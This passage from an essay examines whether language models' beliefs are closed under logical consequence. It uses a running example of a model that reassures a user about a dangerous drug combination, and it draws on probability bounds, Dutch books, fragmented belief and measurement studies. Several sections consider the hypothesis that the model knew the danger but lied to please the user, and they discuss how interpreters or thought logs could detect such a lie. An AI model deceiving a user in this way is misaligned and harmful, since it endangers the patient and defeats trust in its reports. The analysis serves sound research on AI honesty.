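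The sum should include only the premises that the argument needs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding an irrelevant premise raises the calculated limit on the conclusion's uncertainty from 5/11 to 9/11, although the conclusion is no less certain than before. A model may affirm fifty things about Velarin, but only its credences in *p* and *q* matter here.

### Scoring the drug example

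A model that accepts the premises but not the conclusion is therefore at fault only if its credence in the conclusion falls below the bound. To test this, a scorer needs the model's credences in *p*, *q* and *r*, and must check that P(*r*) is at least P(*p*) + P(*q*) − 1. The table applies this check to four hypothetical results.

| Credence in *p* | Credence in *q* | Lowest coherent credence in *r* | Model's credence in *r* | Verdict at a threshold of 0.90 |
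|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Believes *p* and *q* but not *r*; no fault |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.60 | Fault; 0.24 too low |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | Fault; 0.12 too low |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Doesn't believe *p*; no fault |

A credence of 0.86 in *r* is acceptable in the first row but a fault in the third. A scorer who records only "yes", "yes" and "not sure" can't tell these cases apart.

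The size of a fault is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading with the model. Suppose she can trade tickets at prices equal to the model's credences, and each ticket pays 1 if its statement is true. In the second row, she sells the model tickets on *p* and *q* for 0.92 each and buys one on *r* for 0.60, which leaves her with 1.24. If *p* and *q* are both true, she pays out 2 and collects 1 on *r*, for a profit of 0.24. If at most one is true, she pays out at most 1 and still makes at least 0.24. Philosophers call a set of bets that wins whatever happens a Dutch book, and its guaranteed profit here equals the model's shortfall.

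Since models' answers fluctuate a little, a scorer should allow some margin. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, adds a tolerance δ, so that a credence in the conclusion counts as a fault only if it is more than δ below Adams's bound. Over a long derivation, these tolerances add up. Suppose a chain starts from a statement with credence 0.95, and each step adds a premise with credence 0.99 and allows a tolerance of 0.01. After ten steps, the scorer can require only that the credence in the conclusion be at least 0.75.

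The bound also has the problem of logical omniscience, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. It is therefore a fair standard only for inferences that are obvious to the model or that its job requires it to make.

However, uncertainty is a poor excuse for what the model told the Ordex user. If it believed *p* and *q* at a threshold of 0.90, its credence in *r* should have been at least 0.80, and its credence that the combination was fine at most 0.20. So it could coherently have said it wasn't sure, but it could not coherently have believed that Velarin was fine. At that threshold, a coherent believer can accept all the premises and believe the conclusion is false only if there are at least nine premises. Adams and Levine made the general point in 1975 that a conclusion can be very uncertain while its premises are nearly certain only if it depends on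 many of them, as in the lottery. A model that is 84 percent sure a combination is dangerous should warn the user, whether or not that counts as belief.

### Give up closure or demand stability

The philosopher David Christensen takes the lottery and preface cases as reasons to give up closure for all-or-nothing belief. On his view, logic constrains rational thinkers through their credences, which should obey the laws of probability. A writer can rationally believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains an error.

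Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure by requiring more than high credence for belief. As Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) summarise his condition in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the credence must stay above the threshold when the believer supposes any other statement that she doesn't disbelieve. Suppose someone believes that ticket 1 will lose but leaves open that ticket 2 will win. She must then leave open that one of the two will win, and on that supposition her credence that ticket 1 will lose is only 0.5. Her belief isn't stable, so she should be very confident that ticket 1 will lose without believing it.

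In the drug example, the two theories can give different results. Suppose a model gives credence 0.84 to *p*, *q* and *r* all being true, 0.08 to only *p* being true, and 0.08 to only *q* being true. Its credences in *p* and *q* are then 0.92. A Lockean with a threshold of 0.90 would say it believes *p* and *q* but not *r*. Leitgeb's theory doesn't allow this combination. If the model leaves open that either premise might be false, its credence in each drops to 0.5 on the supposition that one of them is false, so it believes neither. Otherwise, it rules out both kinds of error and believes all three statements, which means lowering the threshold to 0.84.

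The difficulty with this theory is that beliefs depend on which possibilities the believer distinguishes. Suppose the model also considers the 1,000-ticket lottery. It can't rule out the statement "either *p* and *q* are both true and ticket 1 wins, or one of them is false". Given that statement, its credence that *p* and *q* are both true is about half a percent. So thinking about a lottery would make the model lose its beliefs about medicines. Leitgeb accepts this dependence on context, which may be tolerable for a person with a definite question in mind, but nobody knows which possibilities to use for a language model. Christensen's approach suits a scorer better because it requires only credences and Adams's bound.

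Some philosophers reject the link between belief and credence altogether. In *Rationality*, Weatherson (2024) argues that a person can rationally have a credence of 1 in a statement without believing it. If he is right, knowing all of a model's credences exactly wouldn't be enough to determine what it believes, although the scorer could still test those credences for coherence.

### Whether models have credences

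A model computes probabilities all the time, but *Are language models rational?* explains why they aren't obviously credences. They attach to tokens, not statements, and they measure how likely a word is to come next in a text. Hofweber and his co-authors answer this doubt with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that *s*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes to get as(*s*), and do the same for all the ways of saying no to get ds(*s*). The model's credence is then

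cr(*s*) = as(*s*) / (as(*s*) + ds(*s*)).

If the model gives a probability of 0.60 to affirmative replies, 0.05 to negative ones and 0.35 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, so a model can fail that test.

Hofweber and his co-authors concede that their method doesn't work for models that can lie. This is a serious limitation for the drug example, because if the model knew that the combination was dangerous but would deny it, the formula would give a low credence in *r*, and the scorer would mistake a lie for incoherence. They also hold that it is fair to demand coherence only of models that developers have tuned for truthfulness.

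Keeling and Street (2024) are more doubtful in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability of a token such as "True". Keeling and Street add that all three methods may give false readings even if models do have credences. Smolin and Wilder later found that a single number predicts how a strong model will answer many different requests about a case, which partly addresses this worry.

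### How coherent the measured probabilities are

In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, for example

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

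Larger models came closer to zero than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent. The models' errors resembled people's, and Zhu and Griffiths suggest that something pulls each judgement towards the middle of the scale. Such a pull would hide some breaches of Adams's bound, because it lowers the bound more than it lowers a high credence in *r*.

Newer models do much better. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts on the English questions, while Mistral Large did so 10 percent of the time. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models a harder task. One problem was about whether a textile plant would close, given reports from newspapers with different track records. In separate calls, he asked how likely the closure was, how likely a certain newspaper was to be careful,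 how likely the closure was if the newspaper was careful, and how likely it was if the newspaper was careless. The last two answers, weighted by the probability of each case, should add up to the first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. For three of the other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, he found larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions. Within every model, inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate.

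Potash gave the models the same records in every call, so his result doesn't show that they can combine facts from different conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) treat coherence across separate chats as a stricter requirement than coherence within a single chat. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.82 to the two combined. The average profit guaranteed to someone betting against a model ran from 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. This profit rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked several events, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

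A scorer who takes *p*, *q* and *r* from three conversations should therefore expect some incoherence unrelated to this inference. She can measure it by asking for the same credences several times in new conversations, then set the tolerance accordingly. Passing the test doesn't show good judgement, since a model that is certain of everything can be perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy found that a small Qwen model with almost no measured incoherence within one question format was also close to certain about most statements.

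Dies and colleagues come closest to testing Leitgeb's condition on models. For each of 12 open-weight models, they used probes to sort statements into those the model believed, disbelieved or suspended judgement on. For every believed statement *s* and every other statement *x* that the model didn't disbelieve, they ran "Given *x*, *s*" through the model and used a second probe to estimate the credence in *s* given *x*. The stability of a belief is the share of these suppositions under which the credence stays above the threshold. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

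They also measured how far the probes' numbers were from coherence. At most 0.21 percent of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but the typical pair needed only a small adjustment to become so, from 0.015 for cities to 0.062 for definitions. To see whether stability affects behaviour, they matched beliefs of equal credence and had a simulated user dispute them three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the margin of error included zero in 24 of the 36.

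Leitgeb's argument for closure requires every belief to survive every such supposition, and the average medical belief in this study survived only 71 percent. The study also set its threshold at the lowest credence among the statements that the probe classed as believed. That credence can be as low as a third, but Leitgeb requires more than a half. The study therefore gives no reason to think that these models' beliefs are closed under conjunction. Dies and colleagues also caution that the probes' numbers are estimates from the models' activations and may not be the models' credences.

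## Explicit, implicit and divided belief

Uncertainty about the premises can't explain why the model told the Ordex user that Velarin was fine. Whether it nevertheless believed *r*, that nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin, depends on what it is to have a belief. Some philosophers identify beliefs with sentences stored in the mind, and others with patterns in what a person says and does. Still others think one person can have several separate bodies of belief.

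### Stored sentences

Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although hardly anyone had thought about it before Daniel Dennett used it as an example in the 1970s. People have endlessly many beliefs like this, and no brain could store them all separately. Stored-sentence accounts therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which the believer has stored or would report without working them out, from implicit beliefs, which we attribute because they follow from explicit ones.

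Hartry Field proposed a simple version in *Mental Representation* (1978). A person believes a statement if she has stored a sentence with that meaning, or if the statement follows obviously from sentences she has stored. So if the model has stored *p* and *q*, it implicitly believes *r* if the step to *r* is obvious to it. The proposal explains how a finite mind can have endlessly many beliefs. It also avoids the argument that obvious steps add up to full closure, because only stored sentences, not their obvious consequences, can serve as premises.

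But the same rule applies to the tired pharmacist. She had stored both facts, so she implicitly believed that the combination was dangerous while she was sincerely recommending it. A defender can answer that a conclusion is readily available only if its premises come to mind readily. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh. Some book buyers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller stocked it or printed it on demand. Likewise, we may care only whether a believer can use information at once, however she comes by it. On this stricter reading, a model that made an honest mistake didn't believe *r*, because *r* wasn't available when the user needed it.

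William Lycan asked in *Tacit Belief* (1986) how to distinguish implicit beliefs from opinions that a person would form only when asked. Readiness to say yes isn't enough to show an implicit belief, since the person may form the belief because of the question. Robert Audi distinguished the two in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). A woman who knows her phone number has a belief about it even while thinking of something else. If she has never added up its digits, she has no belief about their sum, only a disposition to form one. By Audi's distinction, the model had two beliefs about medicines and at most a disposition to form a third.

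This verdict fits the pharmacist's own report that she hadn't made the connection. It is harder to apply to a language model, which computes every answer afresh. Even its statement that Velarin contains somatine is in a sense something it works out, and if that makes a belief new, the model has no standing beliefs. A better test is what an answer depends on. Suppose researchers alter the weights so that the model no longer connects Velarin with somatine. If it still warns Ordex users against taking Velarin, it must have learned *r* separately, perhaps from a leaflet. If the warning disappears, the model was deriving it from the ingredient.

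### Levesque's logic and awareness

The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned the distinction into a formal system in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Instead of complete possible worlds, he used situations, which can make a statement true, false, both or neither. A believer explicitly believes a statement if it is true in every situation that she leaves open. She implicitly believes it if it is true in every ordinary possible world that fits one of those situations. Implicit belief is then fully closed under logical consequence, while explicit belief isn't.

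A model can believe something implicitly without believing it explicitly. Suppose the model has already applied the general warning to Velarin, so that it explicitly believes *p* and "not *p*, or *r*". Suppose it also leaves open a situation in which *p* is both true and false and *r* is neither. Both premises are true in that situation, the second because *p* is false there, but *r* isn't true, so the model doesn't explicitly believe *r*. It still believes *r* implicitly, because implicit belief depends only on possible worlds, and *p* can't be both true and false in a possible world.

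Explicit belief in this sense takes little computation. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove that, for a closely related logic, a quick test determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises. We write the premises and the conclusion as collections of "or" statements. The conclusion follows if each of its "or" statements contains every part of some "or" statement among the premises. In the drug example, the premises are "*p*" and "not *p*, or *r*". The conclusion "*r*" doesn't contain every part of either premise, so it fails the test.

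However, the logic has several problems as an account of belief. "Velarin contains somatine or Rome is in Italy" passes its test for explicit belief, though it is a useless consequence that nobody stores. The model can miss *r* only by leaving open that Velarin both contains somatine and doesn't, a possibility the pharmacist never entertained. Explicit beliefs are also closed under conjunction, so the logic automatically joins premises from different conversations, which is the step that most plausibly failed. Levesque's defenders can say that the logic describes what a fast reasoner can safely conclude, which is a good reason to use it in a database but doesn't establish what the model believed.

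Many later logicians define explicit belief as implicit belief accompanied by awareness, which Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes as the standard framework. On this definition, the pharmacist lacked an explicit belief in *r* because she hadn't thought of the combination. But a model that has just read a question about Velarin and Ordex is presumably aware of *r*. Fagin and colleagues show that anyone who explicitly knows *p* and "if *p*, then *r*", and is aware of *r*, explicitly knows *r*. If the same holds for belief, the reply can't have been an honest mistake about the step from those two beliefs to *r*. Fagin and colleagues also consider a stricter sense of awareness, in which an agent is aware of a statement only if she can compute whether it is true. In that sense, the reply could be an honest mistake, but only because being "aware" of *r*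 now requires the ability to draw the inference.

### Interpretation and dispositions

Donald Davidson and Dennett approach belief from the perspective of an interpreter trying to make sense of what someone says and does. For Davidson, a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs. If someone says that Velarin contains somatine but denies that swallowing Velarin means swallowing somatine, and sees no point in looking for somatine in a Velarin tablet, it is doubtful that she believes anything about ingredients. An interpreter therefore has to find a speaker largely coherent in order to attribute any beliefs to the speaker.

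One missed inference is compatible with that condition, as it is with Cherniak's. If the model usually connects ingredients with warnings, an interpreter can say that it believes *p* and *q* and has made a mistake about *r*. If it never does, whether it believes *p* and *q* is also in doubt. Critics object that a demand for coherence makes real irrationality impossible to describe, because the interpreter has to keep reinterpreting the speaker until the contradiction disappears. Davidson answered in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) by dividing the mind into parts, each coherent enough to interpret.

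Dennett's interpreter attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. A medical assistant that has read both leaflets ought to believe *r*, so the interpreter wrongly predicts a warning. In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change from a quarter. We could say he believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that 25 minus 12 is 11, but either belief would lead us to expect other mistakes that he may not make. Dennett concludes that no set of beliefs need fit the error exactly. To explain it, we have to look at how the boy does his sums.

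There may also be no fact about what the model believed regarding the combination, which is a problem for anyone trying to decide whether it lied. But the method gives a clear result when the pattern in the model's answers is clear. If the model warned everyone except users who had said how badly they wanted a Velarin, the hypothesis that it believes *r* and wants to please would predict its answers much better than the hypothesis that it made a mistake.

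Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants one, offer one to a thirsty guest and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. She will also tend to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Drawing obvious conclusions is only one of these dispositions, so a person can fail to draw one and still have the belief. Some people have only part of a cluster. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous judgements of individuals are systematically racist. He calls this in-between believing. A model that accepts *r* when someone sets out both premises, but reassures the Ordex user, could be in such a state about *r*.

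Describing someone as in between believing and disbelieving hides differences that matter. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. They then imagine a second witness who does the reverse, picking beardless men and having the artist draw a beard. Both are in between believing and disbelieving that the culprit had a beard, yet they will act differently at the next line-up. Saying that both are confused, or that both hold contradictory beliefs, also misses this difference. Schwitzgebel can reply that a full description would list each witness's dispositions. Elga and Rayo's own proposal is a way to organise that list.

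### Divided belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described three inconsistent beliefs he once held: that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and never all three together. He thought his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, which he relied on in different situations. Once he put the three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

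On the view called divided belief, or fragmentation, one believer can hold several bodies of belief that are active in different situations and not combined. The model might have *p* in one body of belief, *q* in another, and a false opinion about the combination in a third. It would then believe both premises but not *r*, which they jointly entail, because it had never put them together. Robert Stalnaker used this idea in *Inquiry* (1984) to explain why people aren't logically omniscient. On his account, each of a person's belief states is closed under entailment, but the person doesn't merge them. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) takes up his further suggestion that a person's actions can all be rational even if no single picture of the world guides them all.

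Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that divided belief can even be useful. Our senses produce beliefs immediately but are sometimes wrong. If each new belief immediately affected all our others, a single illusion could do a lot of damage. Forgetting protects language models in a similar way. When a user pastes in a false leaflet about Velarin, the error normally stays in that conversation.

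The best argument for the view is that people can use some information for one purpose and not for another. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

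We might say instead that Jack forms the belief only when the first question reminds him. Elga and Rayo ask what in his earlier state of mind let him answer so easily. If the answer is a memory that some questions bring back and others don't, the explanation still relies on a relation between information and questions. Their point is a reason to count Jack's memory as some kind of belief, but it doesn't refute Audi's verdict on the drug example. The pharmacist's two stored beliefs and her ability to reason can explain how quickly she saw that *r*, even if she didn't believe it beforehand.

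### An access table for the drug example

Elga and Rayo describe such minds with an access table. One column lists elicitation conditions, and the other lists the information available in each, which may be false. The table below covers three imaginary models, one for each description of the Velarin reply.

| Elicitation condition | Honest mistake | Lie | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether Velarin contains somatine | *p* | *p* | *p* |
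| Asked whether people on Ordex can take somatine | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| Asked to consider both facts together, then about the combination | *p*, *q* and *r* | *p*, *q* and *r* | *p*, *q* and *r* |
| Asked directly whether people on Ordex should avoid Velarin | Velarin is fine with Ordex | *r* | Nothing about the combination |
| Asked by an Ordex user for advice about a headache | Velarin is fine with Ordex | *r* | Nothing about the combination |

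All three models give the Ordex user the same reassuring answer. They also match in the first three rows, so a researcher can't tell them apart by asking about the premises, separately or together. Asking directly is more informative, since the lying model may tell the truth when it has nothing to gain from a lie, though it may lie there too. An access table predicts behaviour only if we also specify what the agent wants. We'd expect "Velarin is fine" both from a model that wants to help but has the wrong information and from a model that has *r* and wants to please.

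Elga and Rayo reject the rule that whatever appears in at least one row counts as a belief. Stalnaker relied on a principle of this kind, and Lewis tentatively accepted one for knowledge. The rule implies that the honestly mistaken model believes *r* and also believes that Velarin is fine. Elga and Rayo object to it because of cases like that of a crossword solver who can't fill in the blanks before "MT". She knows that "dreamt" is an English word, but while she is stuck, the information that would solve the puzzle isn't available to her. They show that a high credence in one row isn't enough for confidence, and that requiring it in every row would imply that she lacks a belief she obviously has.

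They suggest instead that we attribute a belief when the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that usually goes with it. The honestly mistaken model had *r* only when someone gave it both premises. Otherwise it would reassure patients, fail to suggest another painkiller, and accept a leaflet that called the combination safe, so it didn't believe *r*. The model that lied had *r* in every row where the combination came up, so it did believe *r*, and its wish to please explains why it gave no warning. These two cases are clear, although "enough" is vague and some models will fall in the middle.

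This theory requires closure only within single rows. In each condition, a logically competent agent must have available the obvious consequences among the statements she is attending to. A competent model attends to *p*, *q* and *r* in the combined row, so it must have *r* available there. It need not have *r* available when it is attending only to a headache and a brand name. An agent can meet this requirement without being logically omniscient, because the steps of a long proof can be available in different rows. Elga and Rayo give the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood every rule of the system he had invented. He didn't notice that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, because he had never considered all the relevant steps together.

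In their model of reasoning, an agent attends to one group of statements after another, and each insight then becomes available in every row. They assume perfect memory for simplicity. A chain of thought also makes a language model's insights available in every row, but only while a conversation lasts. The next conversation usually begins with the old table, so the model may have to discover the danger again for each patient who asks.

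### One believer or a group

The model's three conversations about Velarin and Ordex look rather like people who haven't told one another what they believe. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, built a logic on this comparison. They treat an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. These clusters, which they call frames of mind, may contradict one another. Each frame leaves open a set of possibilities, and the agent believes a statement if it is true in every possibility in at least one of these sets.

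Seven combinations of truth and falsity for *p*, *q* and *r* are logically possible. When the model is thinking about ingredients, it leaves open the three in which *p* is true. In one of these, *q* and *r* are both false, so the model believes neither *q* nor *r* in this frame. When it is thinking about the Ordex warning, it leaves open the three in which *q* is true, and in one of these, *p* and *r* are both false. So the model believes *p* in one frame and *q* in the other, but it doesn't believe "*p* and *q*" or *r* in either.

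Only the combination in which all three statements are true belongs to both sets, so a reasoner who pooled the two frames would rule out the other six and believe *r*. Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. If one pharmacist knows Velarin's ingredients and a colleague knows the Ordex warning, they have distributed knowledge of the danger, even if neither suspects it. In the later journal version of their paper, Fagin and Halpern treat an agent's implicit belief in roughly this way, as the result of pooling the agent's own frames of mind.

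Pooling works badly when the frames conflict. If the model sincerely thinks that Velarin is fine, it has a third frame, which leaves open only the three combinations in which *r* is false. No combination is left open by all three frames. Since no possibility remains in which any statement is false, the pooled frames support every statement, including *r* and its denial. Anyone who credits the model with what it would know by pooling therefore has to say which frames to pool, and if they leave out the one behind the reassuring reply, they have to justify that.

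The logic also assumes perfect reasoning within each frame of mind. It drops closure over several premises but keeps single-premise closure, so a mathematician who has all her axioms in one frame believes every theorem that follows from them. Its defenders therefore have to combine it with some limit on reasoning within a frame. The idealisation matters little for the drug example, which needs two premises from different places.

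Whether a model is more like one believer or a group depends on where its premises are stored. If both are in the weights, then in its conversation with the Ordex user the model has access, in principle, to everything it used in the other conversations. It resembles a single person who fails to recall something she knows more than it resembles two pharmacists with different training, so it makes sense to say that it missed an obvious consequence of its own beliefs.

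Now suppose that the Ordex warning came from a document pasted into the earlier conversation and was not in the model's training data. The conversation with the Ordex user then contains no trace of *q*, and the model couldn't recover it by reasoning. The comparison with a group fits this case better, because knowledge of the danger is distributed across two conversations that share no information unless the software transfers it. When the model answered the Ordex user, it didn't believe *q*, so it didn't fail to infer anything from *p* and *q*. A researcher testing whether a model respects closure has to rule this out first, for instance by asking about the warning in a new conversation without the document.

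Another part of the logic, Fagin and colleagues' account of narrow-minded agents, fits both cases. In each frame of mind, such an agent refuses to admit that it has any other. It believes that it is consistent, whether or not it is, and that it draws all the conclusions it should. A model with no memory of its other conversations could be in much the same position. If the Ordex user asked whether the model had ever said anything that conflicted with its advice, a sincere "no" would be no evidence of whether its beliefs were consistent.

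### Whether divided belief predicts anything

If we can divide a model's beliefs however we like, we can explain away any contradiction in what it says by assigning each statement to a different fragment. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the theory of fragmented belief is empty for a related reason. Its supporters say that a belief guides behaviour when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby finds no account of what it means for a fragment to be active except that its beliefs guide behaviour, which makes the explanation circular.

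Psychologists could fill the gap by discovering when particular memories come to mind. For example, someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until she sees the letters "Sal". Norby replies that all the predictions would then come from these discoveries, and that fragments would add nothing. Cues also bring back single memories without activating everything stored with them. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not of her beliefs about spiders, even if one memory system holds both.

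He also considers the weaker claim that whoever believes something acts on it in some circumstances. This is too weak to pick out belief. In an example adapted from Stalnaker, a speaker complains that the man with the gold tooth has stolen his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may still act as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Language models often do the same. A model asked to pretend to be Qwen will talk as if it were Qwen until the pretence ends.

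The gold tooth example is a problem for anyone who thinks one row of an access table is enough for belief, but not for Elga and Rayo, who require a sufficient share of the usual behaviour. They agree that a table with too many rows would be empty, because it would only list an agent's habits. They say rows should be fine enough to account for as much rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They leave the underlying mechanism open, as ordinary decision theory does when it attributes credences. Their rule for choosing rows is sensible, but it doesn't stop a theorist from adding a row whenever the model does something unexpected.

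To meet the objection, she has to fix the rows before she sees all the answers. Suppose a few trials suggest that the model has *r* when a question mentions somatine and lacks it when the question gives only brand names. If that table is right, then in new trials the model will warn an Ordex user who asks about "Velarin, the somatine tablet", however the user words the rest of the message, but will miss the danger when the user writes only "Velarin". If changing "headache" to "migraine" affects the answers just as much, the table is wrong. Smolin and Wilder's method of predicting some of a model's answers from others could show whether attributing two bodies of belief to the model predicts its answers better than attributing one, and by enough to justify the extra complexity.

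*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes the view that a thinker's beliefs are divided from the rival view that she has limited power to process her representations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds fragmentation promising but calls it "a crude simplification", mentions a chess player who doesn't realise that his move leads to an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the whole board, so it is hard to say which two bodies of belief he has failed to combine. The two views make different predictions about the Ordex user's case, which we could test by pasting both leaflets into the conversation. If the model's beliefs were divided, it should now give the warning. If it still says that Velarin is fine, and has no motive to lie, the problem is more likely to be how it processes the two facts.

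## Criteria proposed for belief in language models

Philosophers developed these accounts of belief for people, whose minds nobody can copy or reset. Researchers can copy and reset a language model, and can also record its activations. But some methods for studying people's beliefs don't work on models. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event will win them a dollar if it happens. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. They therefore look for beliefs inside the model and propose four criteria for recognising one.

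### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

The first criterion is accuracy. A representation that marks statements as true or false should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy can only be tested on settled facts, such as the locations of cities, and not on disputed questions such as the merits of Keynesian economics. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work for cities, numbers and medicines. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it chooses its words. It would be evidence of use if researchers pushed a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

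The remaining criterion, coherence, has two parts. First, the beliefs should be nearly consistent or, if they come in degrees, roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the measured belief. Second, the representation should work across logical combinations of sentences, which Herrmann and Levinstein call richness. For example, a method that can read a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read its belief in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

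They give three reasons for requiring coherence. Decision theorists and philosophers of interpretation usually define degrees of belief over a whole system of statements, including their combinations, and expect those degrees to obey the laws of probability. Coherence also matters for measurement, since a good instrument gives the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Finally, coherence lets us see the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model strongly believed "seven is larger than two" but not "two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be hard to say what it believed.

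Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets the criteria, the more useful it is to call it a belief. No single criterion is enough. For instance, a probe that detects what most Westerners believe could give fairly coherent results without showing what the model believes.

Richness requires the method to give some reading for "*p* and *q*", but that reading may be "false", so richness doesn't amount to closure. Consistency limits which readings are acceptable. If a model has a credence of 0.92 in each premise and 0.60 in *r*, its credence in *r* is 0.24 below Adams's bound. This would count slightly against treating the representation as belief, but it wouldn't justify saying that the model believed *r*. Under these criteria, an interpreter has to measure the model's attitude to *r* and can't infer it from the model's beliefs in *p* and *q*.

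But measuring it means running a sentence about Velarin and Ordex through the model, which may prompt the inference. Chalmers faces a similar difficulty with thought logging, his proposal for a system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. Because a complete list could be infinite, he suggests recording only active judgments or the most significant attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet some condition. A log of active judgments from the Ordex conversation would include *r* only if the model had drawn the conclusion there, while a log compiled by asking questions might include *r* because a question had prompted the model to infer it.

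Chalmers would also like the log to record reasons, with links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. Such a log could help distinguish between the descriptions of the Velarin reply. If it linked the ingredient and the warning to a judgment that the combination was dangerous, followed by a goal of reassuring the user, the model lied. If nothing linked the two facts, the model more likely made a mistake. Nobody can yet build a log like this, but the proposal identifies evidence that would settle the matter. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal. But whether the model actively judged the combination dangerous before it replied is a question of fact.

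### Belief in everything a statement implies

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, set a much stricter standard. They wanted to say what it would take for a model to know something, and one theory they considered, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, is that knowledge is simply true belief. For this theory they defined a demanding kind of belief, which they write as belief⁺. A model believes⁺ *p* if

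1. it believes *p*, meaning that it has high confidence in *p* compared with the alternatives;
2. it believes every statement that *p* implies;
3. it believes no statement that implies not-*p*.

Sartwell himself claimed only that no belief stands alone, so that nobody could believe Goldbach's conjecture and have no related beliefs. That is a reason to require some related beliefs, but not all of them. The second condition is unrestricted single-premise closure, so it brings back logical omniscience. Since *p* entails every logical truth, a model that failed to accept one very long tautology wouldn't believe⁺ anything. The formal version in the paper's appendix is even stronger. It uses the "if … then" of elementary logic, on which "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *q* is true, so a model that believed⁺ anything would have to believe every truth. This is presumably a mistake, and requiring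 that *p* entail *q* would correct it.

Belief⁺ also treats missed consequences differently from the constitutive reading of closure. Suppose a model believes "*p* and *q*" but not *r*, which follows from it. A defender of the constitutive reading says that the model must believe *r* anyway, and so takes its belief in the premises as evidence of a hidden belief in the conclusion. By the definition of belief⁺, the missing conclusion means that the model doesn't believe⁺ "*p* and *q*". Someone who used belief⁺ to label lies could therefore never infer from the model's acceptance of the premises that it had lied about Velarin.

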